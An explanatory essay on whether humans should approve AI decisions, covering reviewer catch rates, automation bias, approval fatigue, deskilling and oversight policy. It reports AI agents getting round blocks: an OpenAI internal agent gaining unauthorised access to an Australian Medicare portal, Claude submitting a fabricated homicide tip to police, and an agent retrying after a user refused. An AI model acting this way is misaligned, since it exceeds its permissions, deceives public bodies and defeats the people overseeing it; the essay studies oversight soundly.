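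A 2018 crash in Arizona shows part of this pattern. An Uber self-driving test car killed Elaine Herzberg, the first pedestrian to die in a crash with such a car. Investigators found that the car's software had failed to identify her correctly and that Uber had disabled the built-in emergency braking while the software was driving. Prosecutors decided that Uber was not criminally liable. The safety driver, who had been looking at a phone, later pleaded guilty to endangerment. She shared the blame because she had a way to prevent the crash, but she was the only party to the failure whom a criminal court punished.

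A benefit official who signs 400 drafts a day has less control than that driver. Having the official sign may also weaken accountability higher up. Wilson and colleagues quote the legal scholar Ben Green, who argues that human oversight policies let agencies adopt flawed algorithms and "shirk accountability for any harms that result". They add that the European Union's proposed AI Liability Directive, which the Commission has since withdrawn, would have strengthened the incentive to name a token reviewer, because it excluded systems in which a human played a role.

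Some defenders accept all this and ask for more than a named person to hold responsible. Filippo Santoni de Sio and Jeroen van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, require that at least one person involved in designing or using a system understands what it can do and accepts moral responsibility for its effects. That person need not approve individual decisions and could be the head of the benefit office, who chose the software and can switch it off.

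People can be compensated for a decision even if no individual signed off on it. The Australian government paid for Robodebt although software had produced the debts, much as an employer pays for the mistakes of its staff. Japan is among the countries now working out who should be liable when AI is involved. But compensation will not satisfy someone who wants an official to explain the decision and apologise.

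### A hearing by a person

In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment* (2019), which is mainly about criminal justice, Kiel Brennan-Marquez and Stephen Henderson argue that in a democracy the people who judge others should be open to the same kind of judgement themselves. A juror who convicts a neighbour could one day be the defendant. She knows what it would mean to lose her liberty, and she decides as the defendant's equal. A machine can imitate her verdict, but it can't be imprisoned, so it is not the defendant's equal in this sense. This case for human judgement would hold however accurate the machine became.

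The idea fits a jury better than a benefit office. An official might need rent support some day, but a well-paid manager probably will not, and neither exercises much judgement if the rules fix the amount. The idea also requires that the person really judges the case. An official who signs a draft decision in five seconds has not given the claimant a hearing, even if the two could easily swap roles.

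Aziz Huq doubts that a right to a human decision is the best remedy, even where objections to machine decisions are sound. In *A Right to a Human Decision* (2020), he finds that none of the main grounds for such a right justifies it in every case. Human decision-makers are often inaccurate and biased, and their reasoning can be as hard to inspect as a machine's. A person reviewing one case also can't easily notice a flaw that shows only across thousands. Huq prefers a right to a "well-calibrated machine decision", made by a system that meets standards of accuracy, equality, privacy and due process.

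Whether Huq's alternative is better than a human hearing depends on what the hearing is for. If its purpose is to reach correct decisions, the alternative is better wherever the machine is more accurate. But if a hearing expresses the equal standing of the judge and the person judged, a machine cannot replace it, however well calibrated. Existing legal rights to human review do not settle which purpose matters, since lawmakers can have either in mind.

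In *Having Your Day in Robot Court* (2022), Benjamin Minhao Chen, Alexander Stremitzer and Kevin Tobia gave participants in the United States descriptions of legal proceedings, varying whether the judge was human, whether the parties had a hearing and whether they could understand the decision. Participants rated human judges as fairer, other things being equal. But they rated an AI judge that offered a hearing and an understandable decision about as fair as a human judge who offered neither. People may therefore want a human judge partly because they want the chance to speak and to receive an explanation. The participants were judging imagined cases, though, and a defendant facing prison might feel differently.

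### Harm that cannot be undone

If later correction cannot repair a harm, such as an eviction, a check has to come before the decision takes effect. It is worthwhile on average if

p × d × c > k

Human review of every draft is worthwhile when the expected harm it prevents exceeds its cost, including the cost of delay. That expected harm is the chance that a draft is wrong, times the chance that the reviewer catches the error, times the harm that no later correction would repair. If 1% of drafts are wrong, a reviewer catches half of those and each review costs $10, checking every draft is worthwhile when the lasting harm of a wrong decision exceeds $2,000. A wrongful eviction would normally do more harm than that, but a payment that arrives a week late usually would not.

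Decisions about money can also cause permanent harm. Australia repaid the Robodebt money, but the Royal Commission heard from mothers whose sons had taken their own lives after receiving debt notices. An official who classed those debts as reversible because the money could be repaid would have missed this harm.

Critics reply that delay can also do irreversible harm, as in emergency medicine, and that a car braking for a child cannot wait for approval. The formula accounts for this because k includes the harm of delay, and in an emergency k can exceed any benefit from the check. If the reviewer rarely catches errors, d is close to zero and prior approval prevents almost no harm, however grave the decision.

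A rule based on irreversibility also requires someone to recognise in advance which actions are irreversible. That is harder with an agent, which chooses its own steps, than with a system that only drafts rent decisions.

### Two agents on public systems

On 18 June 2026 OpenAI's research team asked an internal AI model to research public spending on medicine. The model was repeatedly blocked and looked for ways round the blocks, according to the Prime Minister of Australia's *Press conference* (2026). It gained unauthorised access to a portal that publishes statistics on Medicare, the national health insurance scheme. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026), which draws on documents tabled in parliament, reports that the model lacked the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models and had first tried and failed to get non-public data from another government body. It then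 found a way to run instructions on the portal's server without an account or password, read parts of internal program files and created a small test file.

The known harm was small. Australia's acting prime minister, Richard Marles, called the impact "relatively minor" and said the data were aggregated statistics, according to Xinhua's *OpenAI breach of Australian healthcare system unacceptable* (2026). OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had reached patient records.

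A month later, Anthropic was testing its AI model Claude Haiku 4.5 by having it invent and carry out tasks on randomly chosen web pages. One page described an unsolved homicide and had a police tip form. The model submitted the form, writing that it recalled seeing "someone matching the description" in the area, although the page contained no description. Anthropic had barred the model from actions including logins, purchases and destructive submissions, but had not told it to avoid forms, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026).

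The police site marked Claude's false tip as spam and never forwarded it to investigators, so it probably wasted little police time. The Philadelphia police still objected that such cases "involve real victims, grieving families and investigators", according to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026).

The table shows how long each incident went unreported. The dates come from Information Age, Novaknown's *Claude Was Told Not to Submit Anything Destructive* (2026) and CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026).

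| | Medicare portal | Philadelphia police |
|---|---|---|
| The agent acts | 19 June, Australian time | 18 July |
| The company has found the incident | By 12 August | 28 September |
| The company tells the public body | 10 September | 7 October |
| Total delay | 83 days | 81 days |
| Known harm | Access to non-public files; no personal data found | A false tip in police records, marked as spam |

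OpenAI emailed its notice to a mailbox for security tips from the public. Services Australia, the agency that runs the portal, noticed it almost 36 hours later. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after the email. Both governments called the companies' delay unacceptable.

Defenders of prior approval can point to these delays, which show how after-the-fact review worked at two of the best-funded AI companies. *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026) quotes the security researcher Ax Sharma, who concluded that other organisations should assume they cannot see what their agents do either, unless they monitor them as they run. Anthropic turned off live internet access for its internal evaluations until it could confirm that its monitoring would reliably catch such behaviour.

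A human approver might not have prevented both incidents. Someone asked to approve a message to a homicide tip line would probably have refused, but a reviewer without security training would have understood little of the Medicare agent's request to the server. OpenAI found the breach by going back over "billions of agent evaluation and training runs", and no company could have people approve every action in that many runs. Requiring approval only before an agent submits anything to an outside body would have covered the tip with far fewer reviews, but it might have missed the breach, which began as research on a public website.

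Neither agent was working in a deployed public service, and two incidents can't give a failure rate without a count of comparable runs, but they do show a common pattern. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), which also covers attempts to reach restricted data and other improper form submissions, describes the impact as minimal. According to Fortune, Anthropic attributes most of the behaviour to "persistence", in which the model works around an obstacle instead of stopping. The Medicare agent did the same. In a benefit office, an agent like that might treat a missing payslip as an obstacle to work around.

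Disclosure may not remain voluntary. Stan (2026) reports in *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* that the White House now requires it.

### Who holds this view, and how far it reaches

The widest formal agreement is UNESCO's non-binding *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence*, which its 193 member states adopted in 2021. It states that, as a rule, "life and death decisions should not be ceded to AI systems", and that humans should make the final determination where a decision is irreversible or hard to reverse. It also accepts that people may choose to hand over control in limited contexts for efficacy, provided that humans remain responsible. Under these terms, a doctor would have to decide whether to withdraw a patient's treatment, but a benefit office could let software approve rent support.

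More recent political statements are broader and less precise. When he announced the Medicare breach, the Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, said that "humans must remain in control". On 30 November 2026 the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on all nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI. In his statement, *We need to draw a line in the sand*, he warned of a tipping point at which AI improves itself without human direction, and proposed a "Manchester Compact" on oversight, disclosure and independent checks during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. This concern is about whether humanity can still direct AI as a whole. A country could sign such a compact and still let software decide millions of small claims, as long as people could change or stop the system.

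AI company leaders argued publicly about a similar question the same month. On 25 November, Axios reported in *AI leaders clash over surrendering human free will* that some Anthropic employees expect humanity to hand decision-making power to superintelligent AI, and think that in many cases it should. Alexandr Wang, who leads AI at Meta, and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, spoke in favour of keeping humans in charge. Anthropic replied that it trains Claude not to undermine human oversight. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called it "absurd" to suggest that he favoured surrendering human free will, as Newsweek reported in *Anthropic CEO warns against handing human control over to AI*, but Axios stood by its story.

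These companies compete with one another, and their leaders risk little by speaking up for human control. For the benefit office, the most useful part of the exchange is Amodei's distinction between AI that governs society and AI that completes a task, such as driving a car. Most disputes about human decision requirements fall between the two. For example, an AI that decides every rent claim, year after year, begins to look as if it is governing, even though each decision looks like a task.

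Surveys find wide public support for human decisions about individuals. In a Pew Research Center survey of 11,004 American adults in December 2022, 71% opposed letting AI make final hiring decisions and 7% favoured it. In a June 2025 Pew survey, half of American adults were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI, and a majority wanted more control over how it is used in their lives.

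In a British survey published in 2023 by the Ada Lovelace Institute and the Alan Turing Institute, 59% of respondents said clear procedures for appealing to a human against an AI decision would make them more comfortable with AI, and 62% said the same of laws and regulations. The figure for laws and regulations rose to 72% in the institutes' 2025 survey. An appeal to a human is a smaller demand than human approval of every decision. The questions in these surveys also did not mention drawbacks of human involvement, such as a longer wait.

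### Where clinicians are scarce

Requiring human decisions is most burdensome where very few people are available to make them, but some defenders still insist on human control there. In *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients*, Brown and Yamoah (2026) argue that every autonomous diagnostic system in Sub-Saharan Africa needs a human override, however well it performs. The override would let a patient or clinician have a professional review the output before anyone acts on it. Health authorities should check that a system has one before they buy it.

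In Tanzania, software screens chest X-rays for tuberculosis, and its main attraction is that it needs no trained reader on site. In an early validation study, the software scored a random patient with tuberculosis above a random patient without it 84% of the time (an area under the curve of 0.84). Brown and Yamoah object that patients do not learn that software has read their X-ray and have no formal way to ask for a human reading. In Zambia, researchers found that AI could match radiologists at reading chest X-rays, but their studies did not address what a patient could do about a wrong result. In Ghana, chatbots on mobile phones advise people on whether to seek care, and are some patients' first contact with any health service.

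Regulators offer little protection in the meantime. Brown and Yamoah note that as of 2024 only seven African countries had drafted national AI strategies and none had brought formal AI regulation into force.

Their proposal requires a review only when someone asks for one. If a review takes ten minutes and 5% of patients request it, one clinician can cover 960 screened patients a day, compared with 48 if she had to approve every result. That answers much of the objection about capacity, provided a clinician is available. Where none is, insisting on an override could mean that patients go without screening, which would make those with undiagnosed tuberculosis no safer. Brown and Yamoah describe their principles as hypotheses and leave the feasibility of overrides in poorly resourced clinics to future research.

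An override on request also works only if the patient has a reason to ask for it. When the software wrongly flags a patient, further tests may reveal the mistake, but a patient it wrongly clears goes home reassured and can infect other people before anyone questions the result.

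## How well human reviewers catch AI errors

A human override or an official's signature protects people only if the reviewer notices that the software was wrong. Both sides of the dispute make assumptions about how often reviewers notice. The most useful measure is the catch rate, the share of the AI's errors that a reviewer stops. But reviewers also overturn decisions that were right. Suppose 50 of 1,000 draft rent decisions are wrong. An official who catches half of the errors and overturns 4% of the 950 correct drafts removes 25 errors and creates 38.

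### Why reviewers miss errors

Most drafts are correct. If 1% are wrong, an official who reads 48 a day encounters an error about every two days. Rarity alone makes people more likely to miss things. In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner asked volunteers to look for tools in cluttered pictures. The volunteers missed 7% of the tools when half the pictures contained one, but 30% when only 1% did. More accurate software can therefore make the reviewer's job harder, because it makes errors rarer. At an error rate of 0.1%, the official would encounter one about once a month.

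Reviewers' attention also fades. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge pointed out that even highly motivated people cannot keep watching something for much more than half an hour if very little happens. Approval fatigue also develops because each request interrupts other work and nearly all are harmless, so reviewers learn that saying yes has no bad consequences. A typical sign is that they approve requests faster even though the requests are as risky as before.

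Automation bias can affect even the first draft that a reviewer checks in the morning. It leads to errors of commission, in which a person follows wrong advice despite evidence against it, as when an official signs a refusal although a payslip in the file shows that the claimant qualifies. It also leads to errors of omission, in which a person fails to act because the machine gave no warning, as when the official overlooks an eviction date that the software did not flag. *The oversight paradox*, a 2026 World Economic Forum opinion article, cites flight-simulator studies in which professional pilots made such errors about 55% of the time, although they had the information to avoid them.

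One reason reviewers miss AI errors is anchoring, the tendency to stay close to an answer seen before forming one's own view. Thomas Dratsch and colleagues (2023), in *Automation Bias in Mammography*, gave 27 radiologists breast scans with suggested categories that supposedly came from AI, some of them deliberately wrong. Very experienced radiologists chose the correct category 82% of the time when the suggestion was right and 46% when it was wrong. For the least experienced, the figures were 80% and 20%.

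Even a reviewer who suspects an error may let it pass. Agreeing takes one click, whereas disagreeing can mean reopening the file, writing a justification and asking a supervisor. Overruling the software is also riskier for the reviewer, because she alone is to blame if its draft was correct, whereas she shares the blame with the software if she signs a wrong one.

### People who see an algorithm's advice

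Much of the early evidence comes from American courts, where judges use risk scores to help decide whom to release before trial. For *Disparate Interactions*, Green and Chen (2019) built a similar score from the records of 47,141 defendants. It was a mediocre predictor, about as good as those in use. Given a random defendant who broke the terms of release and a random one who did not, it rated the first as riskier 67% of the time. They asked 554 people online to each read short profiles of 25 defendants and estimate each defendant's chance of missing a court date or being arrested again. A randomly assigned control group did not see the score.

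Participants earned more for better estimates, on the scale

reward = 1 − (estimate − outcome)²

where the outcome is 1 if the defendant broke the terms and 0 otherwise. An estimate of 50% always earned 0.75. The people who saw the score still did worse than they would have done by copying it. They could not judge how accurate it was, and the more confident participants were in their own performance, the worse they tended to do.

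Green and Chen also measured how strongly the score moved people:

influence = (estimate with score − estimate without) / (score − estimate without)

A risk score's influence is how far it moves people's estimates toward it, as a fraction of the gap between the score and the estimate people make without it. If people estimate a defendant's risk at 30% without the score, the score is 50%, and people who see it estimate 40%, its influence is 0.5. When the score was higher than people's estimates without it, its influence was 25.9% stronger for black defendants than for white ones. Participants were also 36.4% more likely to estimate a risk above the score for black defendants. A score that doesn't take race into account can therefore still lead to racially biased decisions when people use it.

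The participants were members of the public, and judges may behave differently. In a second experiment, Green and Chen added loan applications and varied how people saw the score (*The Principles and Limits of Algorithm-in-the-Loop Decision Making*). Almost every version of the display made people's predictions more accurate than unaided ones. But participants did not learn from any version when to rely on the score and when to ignore it, which a reviewer has to know.

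*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (2024), by Michelle Vaccaro, Abdullah Almaatouq and Thomas Malone, pools 370 results from 106 experiments on many tasks. The experiments measured people alone, AI alone and the two together. On average, the combination did better than people alone but worse than whichever of the two was better by itself. The shortfall was small, at 0.23 standard deviations.

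The average combines two opposite effects. When people alone outperformed the AI, the combination beat people alone by 0.46 standard deviations, but when the AI was better, the combination did worse than the AI alone by 0.54. In one experiment on spotting fake hotel reviews, people were right 55% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 69%. In another, on identifying birds, people were right 81% of the time, the AI 73% and the two together 90%. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI.

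This is awkward for a policy of introducing AI because it outperforms staff and then having the same staff correct it. Two common remedies, explaining the AI's answer and stating its confidence, made no reliable difference. But the experiments date from 2020 to 2023, and most were not designed to find the best way to divide work between people and AI.

Doctors trained to use AI can still be misled by its errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a randomised trial in Pakistan of 44 doctors who had all completed 20 hours of training in AI. Each doctor worked through six written cases with advice from a chatbot. For half of the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in the advice on three cases. That group scored 73.3% on diagnostic reasoning, compared with 84.9% for the doctors whose advice was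 correct. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 percentage points. If the whole loss came from the three cases with flawed advice, it averaged about 28 points on those cases.

The trial had no group working without AI, so it cannot show whether doctors would have done better by ignoring the chatbot. The chatbot was a 2024 model, but its age matters less than usual because the researchers wrote the errors themselves. A newer model would make fewer mistakes, but nothing in the trial suggests that doctors would spot the remaining ones more easily.

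### People who approve an agent's actions

Reviewers of AI agents have a different job from the doctors and the mock judges. They often see a request to do something, with little of the work behind it. Three experiments in 2026 planted errors in an agent's work and counted how many people stopped: Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), a study of programmers by Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, and one of ordinary users by Yan (2026), in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*

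| | Reviewers | What they had to catch | Share caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 1,053 paid professional testers | One clearly dangerous command in a coding session | 13.6% |
| Dissanayake and colleagues | 36 people who could program in Python | A hidden defect in code that passed the visible checks | 39% |
| Yan | 34 people from outside the software industry, approving every action | Seven actions that went beyond the user's request, out of 18 | 60% |

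The testers in the Anthropic study caught about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session, but only about 5% after 50 or more prompts. This is the clearest measurement of approval fatigue so far. A separate AI classifier blocked 89% of the same commands, regardless of session length. It blocked 800 commands that testers approved, while testers blocked 6 that it let through. Adding a human approver after the classifier would therefore have raised the catch rate from 89.0% to 89.6%.

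Anthropic used these results to justify making the automated check, rather than per-action approval, the default for new Claude Code sessions on its individual and team plans in August 2026. The company has a commercial interest in the results, and the testers had less to lose than a developer would because they were not working on their own projects. The announcement also omits how often the classifier blocked harmless commands, which matters because a system that blocked everything would have a perfect catch rate.

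Data from real use are harder to interpret. Claude Code users approve 97% of permission requests, but that does not by itself show careless review, because if only 1% of requests are dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99%. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval and 2.4% of those with the automated check contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly asked for. However, users chose which mode to work in, so the two groups of sessions may differ in other ways, and an AI model graded the harm.

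Dissanayake and colleagues found that people are poor judges of how careful they have been. Each participant completed six tasks with a coding agent, two of which had silent defects. The researchers had warned everyone that the visible checks covered only basic functions. Participants still rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the cases where they missed a defect. In *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, Dhanorkar (2026) found that experienced developers can make the same mistake in their daily work by treating passing tests as a guarantee of correct code.

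A visible failure made participants more vigilant, but only briefly. They caught 12 of 24 silent defects that came immediately after a task in which the checks had failed, and 1 of 11 when there was one correct task in between. The second figure comes from only six people, though it fits the effect of rare errors, since one success was apparently enough to make participants expect the next piece of work to be fine again.

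In Yan's study, 34 people supervised an AI assistant through a simulated day of email and travel. They approved 96 of the 238 requests that went beyond the instructions. These included requests to read private messages and permanently delete an old timesheet. They also included a request to phone the airport to confirm a flight, which 30 people allowed and few would call harmful. Excluding the phone call, participants approved about a third of the requests that went beyond the instructions. They spent an average of eight seconds on each of their 18 decisions.

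Some requests give users too little information to review them carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports, users had switched on automatic approval, often to avoid hundreds of prompts. In 31, the prompt did not show what the action would do. For example, a request to run a setup script looks routine, but approving it authorises whatever code the script contains. An agent may also keep trying after a user refuses a request. A software practitioner interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) had refused several requests, but the agent tried another approach, and the practitioner could not tell whether it still respected the limit.

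### How skill fades

Bainbridge's central irony is that automation leaves people with the hardest part of a job while depriving them of practice at it. A plant operator who seldom controls the process by hand becomes slower and clumsier at it, yet has to take over when something unusual goes wrong, which is when skill matters most. She also saw that if a company installs a computer because it decides better or faster than people, its operators cannot check each decision as it happens, no matter how much they practice. They can only judge whether the overall result looks reasonable.

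The best-known evidence from modern AI concerns colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and removes growths called adenomas, which can become cancerous. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk and colleagues studied four Polish centres that introduced AI to highlight suspicious growths on the screen. They compared only examinations done without the AI. Doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of patients in the three months before the AI was introduced and in 22.4% in the three months after. The 19 doctors had each performed more than 2,000 colonoscopies.

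A fall of a fifth within months is large, but some of it may have other causes, because the study was observational and the patients examined without AI may have differed between the two periods. The study also measured how well doctors work without AI, which is a different skill from catching the AI's mistakes. The two are related, since a doctor who has stopped scanning the edges of the picture will probably do worse at both.

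In a benefit office, skill could fade more slowly and less visibly. Officials who draft decisions learn which employers issue confusing payslips and which tenancy records are often out of date. Recruits who only approve drafts may never learn this. No one has yet published a study of benefit officials comparable to the one in Poland.

### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

From 2013 the Dutch tax authority used a model to give childcare benefit applications a risk score, and sent the highest-scoring ones to an official for a manual check. According to Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021), the model's inputs included whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen, and the official knew only that an application had scored high and received no explanation of why.

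Officials then asked parents for evidence. A family could lose the whole year's benefit over a missing signature or a small unpaid contribution, because the authority and the highest administrative court interpreted the law as all or nothing. Many parents had to repay tens of thousands of euros, and some lost their homes. The court changed its interpretation in October 2019. A parliamentary inquiry called the affair an "unprecedented injustice" in December 2020, and the government resigned the following month.

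People were involved throughout, unlike in the fully automated part of Michigan's MiDAS system. Officials opened the files, wrote the letters and defended the decisions in court. But they had no independent information about why they had been given a file, and they could not be lenient once they found a minor fault. Sandra Palmen, a lawyer at the authority, warned in a 2017 memo that it had acted wrongly and should compensate parents. Her superiors did not act on the memo.

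The model's score was only one cause of the scandal. A fraud team had also targeted whole childminding agencies and their customers without using the model, and the all-or-nothing rule would have ruined families even under a paper system. The scandal is therefore weak evidence about automation bias in individual officials, but stronger evidence that assigning an official to each case achieves little if her employer has already decided what she may do.

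### Green's case against human oversight policies

Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, examines 41 laws, policies and guidance documents and finds no good evidence for any of their approaches. Twenty restrict decisions that software makes alone, but a nominal human signature is enough to comply. Fourteen emphasise human discretion, which Green argues people tend to use badly. Police in London, for example, judged a facial recognition system's matches to be correct three times as often as they were. The remaining seven call for "meaningful" oversight without defining it. Reviewers are usually expected to understand the system, but in several experiments explanations made people trust wrong advice more.

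Some of this evidence is open to dispute. Green faults American judges for often detaining defendants whose scores favored release. These judges may have been weighing something the score leaves out, such as a threat to a particular victim. It is hard to say which of their decisions were mistakes, because nobody can observe what a detained defendant would have done if released.

Green's other objection, that oversight requirements help agencies adopt flawed systems, does not depend on the quality of individual overrides. In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Supreme Court of Wisconsin allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, as long as they kept their discretion. It upheld Eric Loomis's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same one without the score. But there is no reason to use the score unless it changes some sentences, and when it does, the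 court's worries about its errors and biases remain.

He proposes a review before agencies adopt algorithms for high-stakes decisions, rather than concluding that software should decide alone. An agency would have to justify its choice in writing and present evidence that the proposed form of human oversight works. The public would then review the justification, and the agency could not use the algorithm without approval. In the Dutch case, the public would have been able to review the use of citizenship as an input before the first family received a letter. But the process would be slow, and if the software changed every few months, the evidence behind its approval could soon be out of date.

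### Protecting the reviewer's judgement

In *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) start from similar evidence but want to repair the review itself. They argue that "oversight degrades the overseer". An agent produces plans, tool calls and explanations faster than its user can follow them, so she approves them by rule of thumb. As she follows less of the work, her understanding declines, and so do the skills she would need to intervene.

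They add that the problem could make itself worse. Developers often use human approval to train or evaluate a system. If tired reviewers approve whatever reads smoothly, training will favour smooth summaries over ones that reveal problems, and the next version will be harder to review. This mechanism is plausible, but its effect has not been measured.

Their remedies involve both the developer and the organisation using the agent. A developer can make the reviewer record her own view before she sees the agent's recommendation, require explicit verification before a consequential step, and group related actions so that she reviews them together. The organisation can schedule breaks, rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and stop rewarding them for speed. It can also assign approvals to people who don't benefit from granting them.

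The most testable proposal is to plant known errors in the agent's output. Airport security does this by inserting images of weapons into X-rays of real bags. In a benefit office, a manager might add a few wrong drafts each week and stop them before they went out. If officials began to miss the errors, they would need a break or retraining. Planting errors also makes errors more common, which should keep reviewers more alert. Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, which an employer could use for other purposes.

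Mitchell and colleagues argue that users may not adapt to agents as they did to search engines, because a search engine returns results for a person to evaluate, whereas an agent asks the person to authorise actions in the middle of a plan. They can say less about whether their remedies work in combination, since studies have tested most of them separately and in other settings. Anthropic looked at the same fatigue and moved routine approvals to a classifier. The two responses are compatible if the classifier handles routine requests and people keep their attention for the rest. Anthropic still recommends that users themselves review high-stakes changes to live systems.

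### When reviewers add accuracy

The strongest evidence that reviewers can catch AI errors comes from Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where a tool scores reports of possible child neglect to help call workers decide which families to investigate. For a time, a glitch produced wrong scores for some families. Maria De-Arteaga, Riccardo Fogliato and Alexandra Chouldechova found, in *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (2020), that workers were less likely to follow the tool when the score they saw was wrong, even where overriding it required a supervisor's approval. The workers did not know about the glitch, but they had spoken to the caller and could look up the family's records, which gave them independent grounds to doubt the score.

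A benefits official has independent grounds for judging an AI's draft only if she checks the records or telephones the claimant. A second official who reads the same draft may make the same mistake as the first.

Making a first judgement before seeing the AI's answer can reduce anchoring. *To Trust or to Think* (Zana Buçinca, Maja Malaya and Krzysztof Gajos, 2021) tested this and similar designs on 199 people choosing ingredients for healthier meals. The designs reduced reliance on wrong AI suggestions more than simple explanations did. Participants gave the lowest ratings to the designs that helped them most, so an employer who chooses software by user satisfaction may well reject the most effective designs.

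Spending more time is also linked to greater accuracy, although it is less certain which causes which. Dissanayake and colleagues found that participants spent 10.8 minutes on tasks in which they resolved the silent defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks in which they missed it. Part of the difference must be the time it took to repair the code. But the successful participants also spent a larger share of the task without typing (62% compared with 43%), which is consistent with reading and thinking.

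Knowledge of the work seems to matter more than familiarity with AI. Advanced programmers resolved 57% of the silent defects and beginners 17%, whereas experience with AI agents made no measurable difference. Participants improved from 28% in the first round to 51% in the second, after the researchers showed them their results. The feedback may have helped, or participants may have got used to the tasks. Officials rarely get feedback, because an error goes unrecorded if the claimant does not appeal.

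Fewer requests should reduce fatigue, as the decline among Anthropic's testers from 17% to 5% suggests. Claude Code users also reject 39% of the plans it proposes but only 3% of individual actions, though people reject plans for many reasons besides danger. Yan's results suggest that reducing the number of requests is not enough on its own. Thirty-five participants set their own rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for actions such as spending money and deleting files. They then received an average of 10.9 requests instead of 18, yet they approved 67% of the overreaching actions they were asked about, compared with 40% among people who were asked about every action individually.

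Participants in this group had chosen "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, which left most decisions for later. Perhaps setting the rules made them feel already protected by the system. The comparison isn't fully randomized, because Yan recruited some of the group separately, and participants in it saw only the requests that their own rules had referred to them. Even so, it shows that an office that cuts the number of approvals should check whether the remaining ones are any better.

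All of this assumes that the reviewer is able and willing to intervene. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) draws on an earlier analysis by Sarah Sterz and colleagues, which holds that effective reviewers need the power to change the outcome, enough knowledge to recognise a problem, control over their attention, and the motivation to do the job properly. The Dutch official arguably lacked the power and the knowledge, and Anthropic's testers arguably lacked control over their attention after their fiftieth prompt.

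Motivation is the easiest condition for employers to overlook. In workshops run by Faas and colleagues, psychologists and computer scientists had 20 minutes to check an AI's grading of 82 exam answers, about 15 seconds each. Many tried to check every answer and found this ineffective and frustrating. They preferred to look for points the AI had awarded without justification, or to focus on borderline cases, where their judgement made a difference to the student.

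### What weak review implies

If reviewers catch 14% of serious errors, the other 86% still reach the public, each with a record that a person approved it. A law that accepts this nominal approval as a safeguard gives claimants little protection. They may be worse off than with no such safeguard if, without it, the agency would have tested the software more thoroughly or decided not to buy it.

A low catch rate does not mean that the AI should decide alone, because it does not measure how often the software is wrong. The same inattentive official could be reviewing a system that errs once in 10,000 claims or once in five, and removing her from the second would let even more wrong decisions through. The agency could also improve her working conditions, have people decide the hard cases from scratch, or stop using the system.

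The meta-analysis by Vaccaro and colleagues gives some support to letting AI decide alone, since people on average made the result worse when the AI was the better performer. To rely on that finding, a benefit office would need to know that its own system outperforms its officials on its own claims. Unlike the researchers, who knew the right answers to their test questions, an office usually doesn't know the right decisions on its claims. It also has to consider which errors do the most damage, because an official who slightly lowers average accuracy might still prevent the few decisions that would make someone lose their home.

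An office can test how well its officials catch AI errors by planting wrong drafts in their normal work. If it plants 100 in a month and the officials catch 14, their true catch rate for errors of that kind is probably between 8% and 22%. The office would have to repeat the test when the software changes, because officials who have learned to recognise one system's mistakes may not recognise the next one's.

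## How much labour is saved when people stop checking every case

Some measurements are available from three fields where people have cut back on checking: breast screening, driverless taxis and software development. People gave up a different step in each. Radiologists in a Swedish trial kept the first reading of each scan but gave up most second readings. Waymo, the leading driverless taxi company in the United States, removed the driver but kept staff to answer the cars' requests for help. By April 2026, one software company was accepting about a third of its code changes without human review.

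### Breast screening with one reader instead of two

Many screening programmes, including Germany's, use double reading, in which two radiologists independently examine each mammogram (an X-ray of the breast) because one may see a cancer that the other misses. They can settle disagreements by discussing the case together. *Nationwide real-world implementation of AI for cancer detection in population-based mammography screening* describes the job as interpreting hundreds of images a week, most with no sign of cancer, at a time when programmes are short of radiologists.

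The MASAI trial (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence) tested whether software could pick out the scans that need a second reader. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers in Sweden randomly assigned 105,934 women to standard double reading or to AI-supported reading. In the AI group, the software gave each scan a risk score from 1 to 10 and marked suspicious areas on the image. One radiologist read the scans scored 1 to 9, and two read those scored 10, according to *Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model*.

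The trial removed only the second reading of low-scoring scans, so a radiologist still read every scan.

Radiologists' reading workload fell by 44% in the trial described in Lund University's *AI support in breast cancer screening*. Double reading takes 200 readings for every 100 women, and a 44% cut leaves 112. Keeping one reader for every scan requires at least 100, so the trial achieved most of the saving possible under that requirement. The saving in hours may be smaller, since the scans that still had two readers were probably slower to read.

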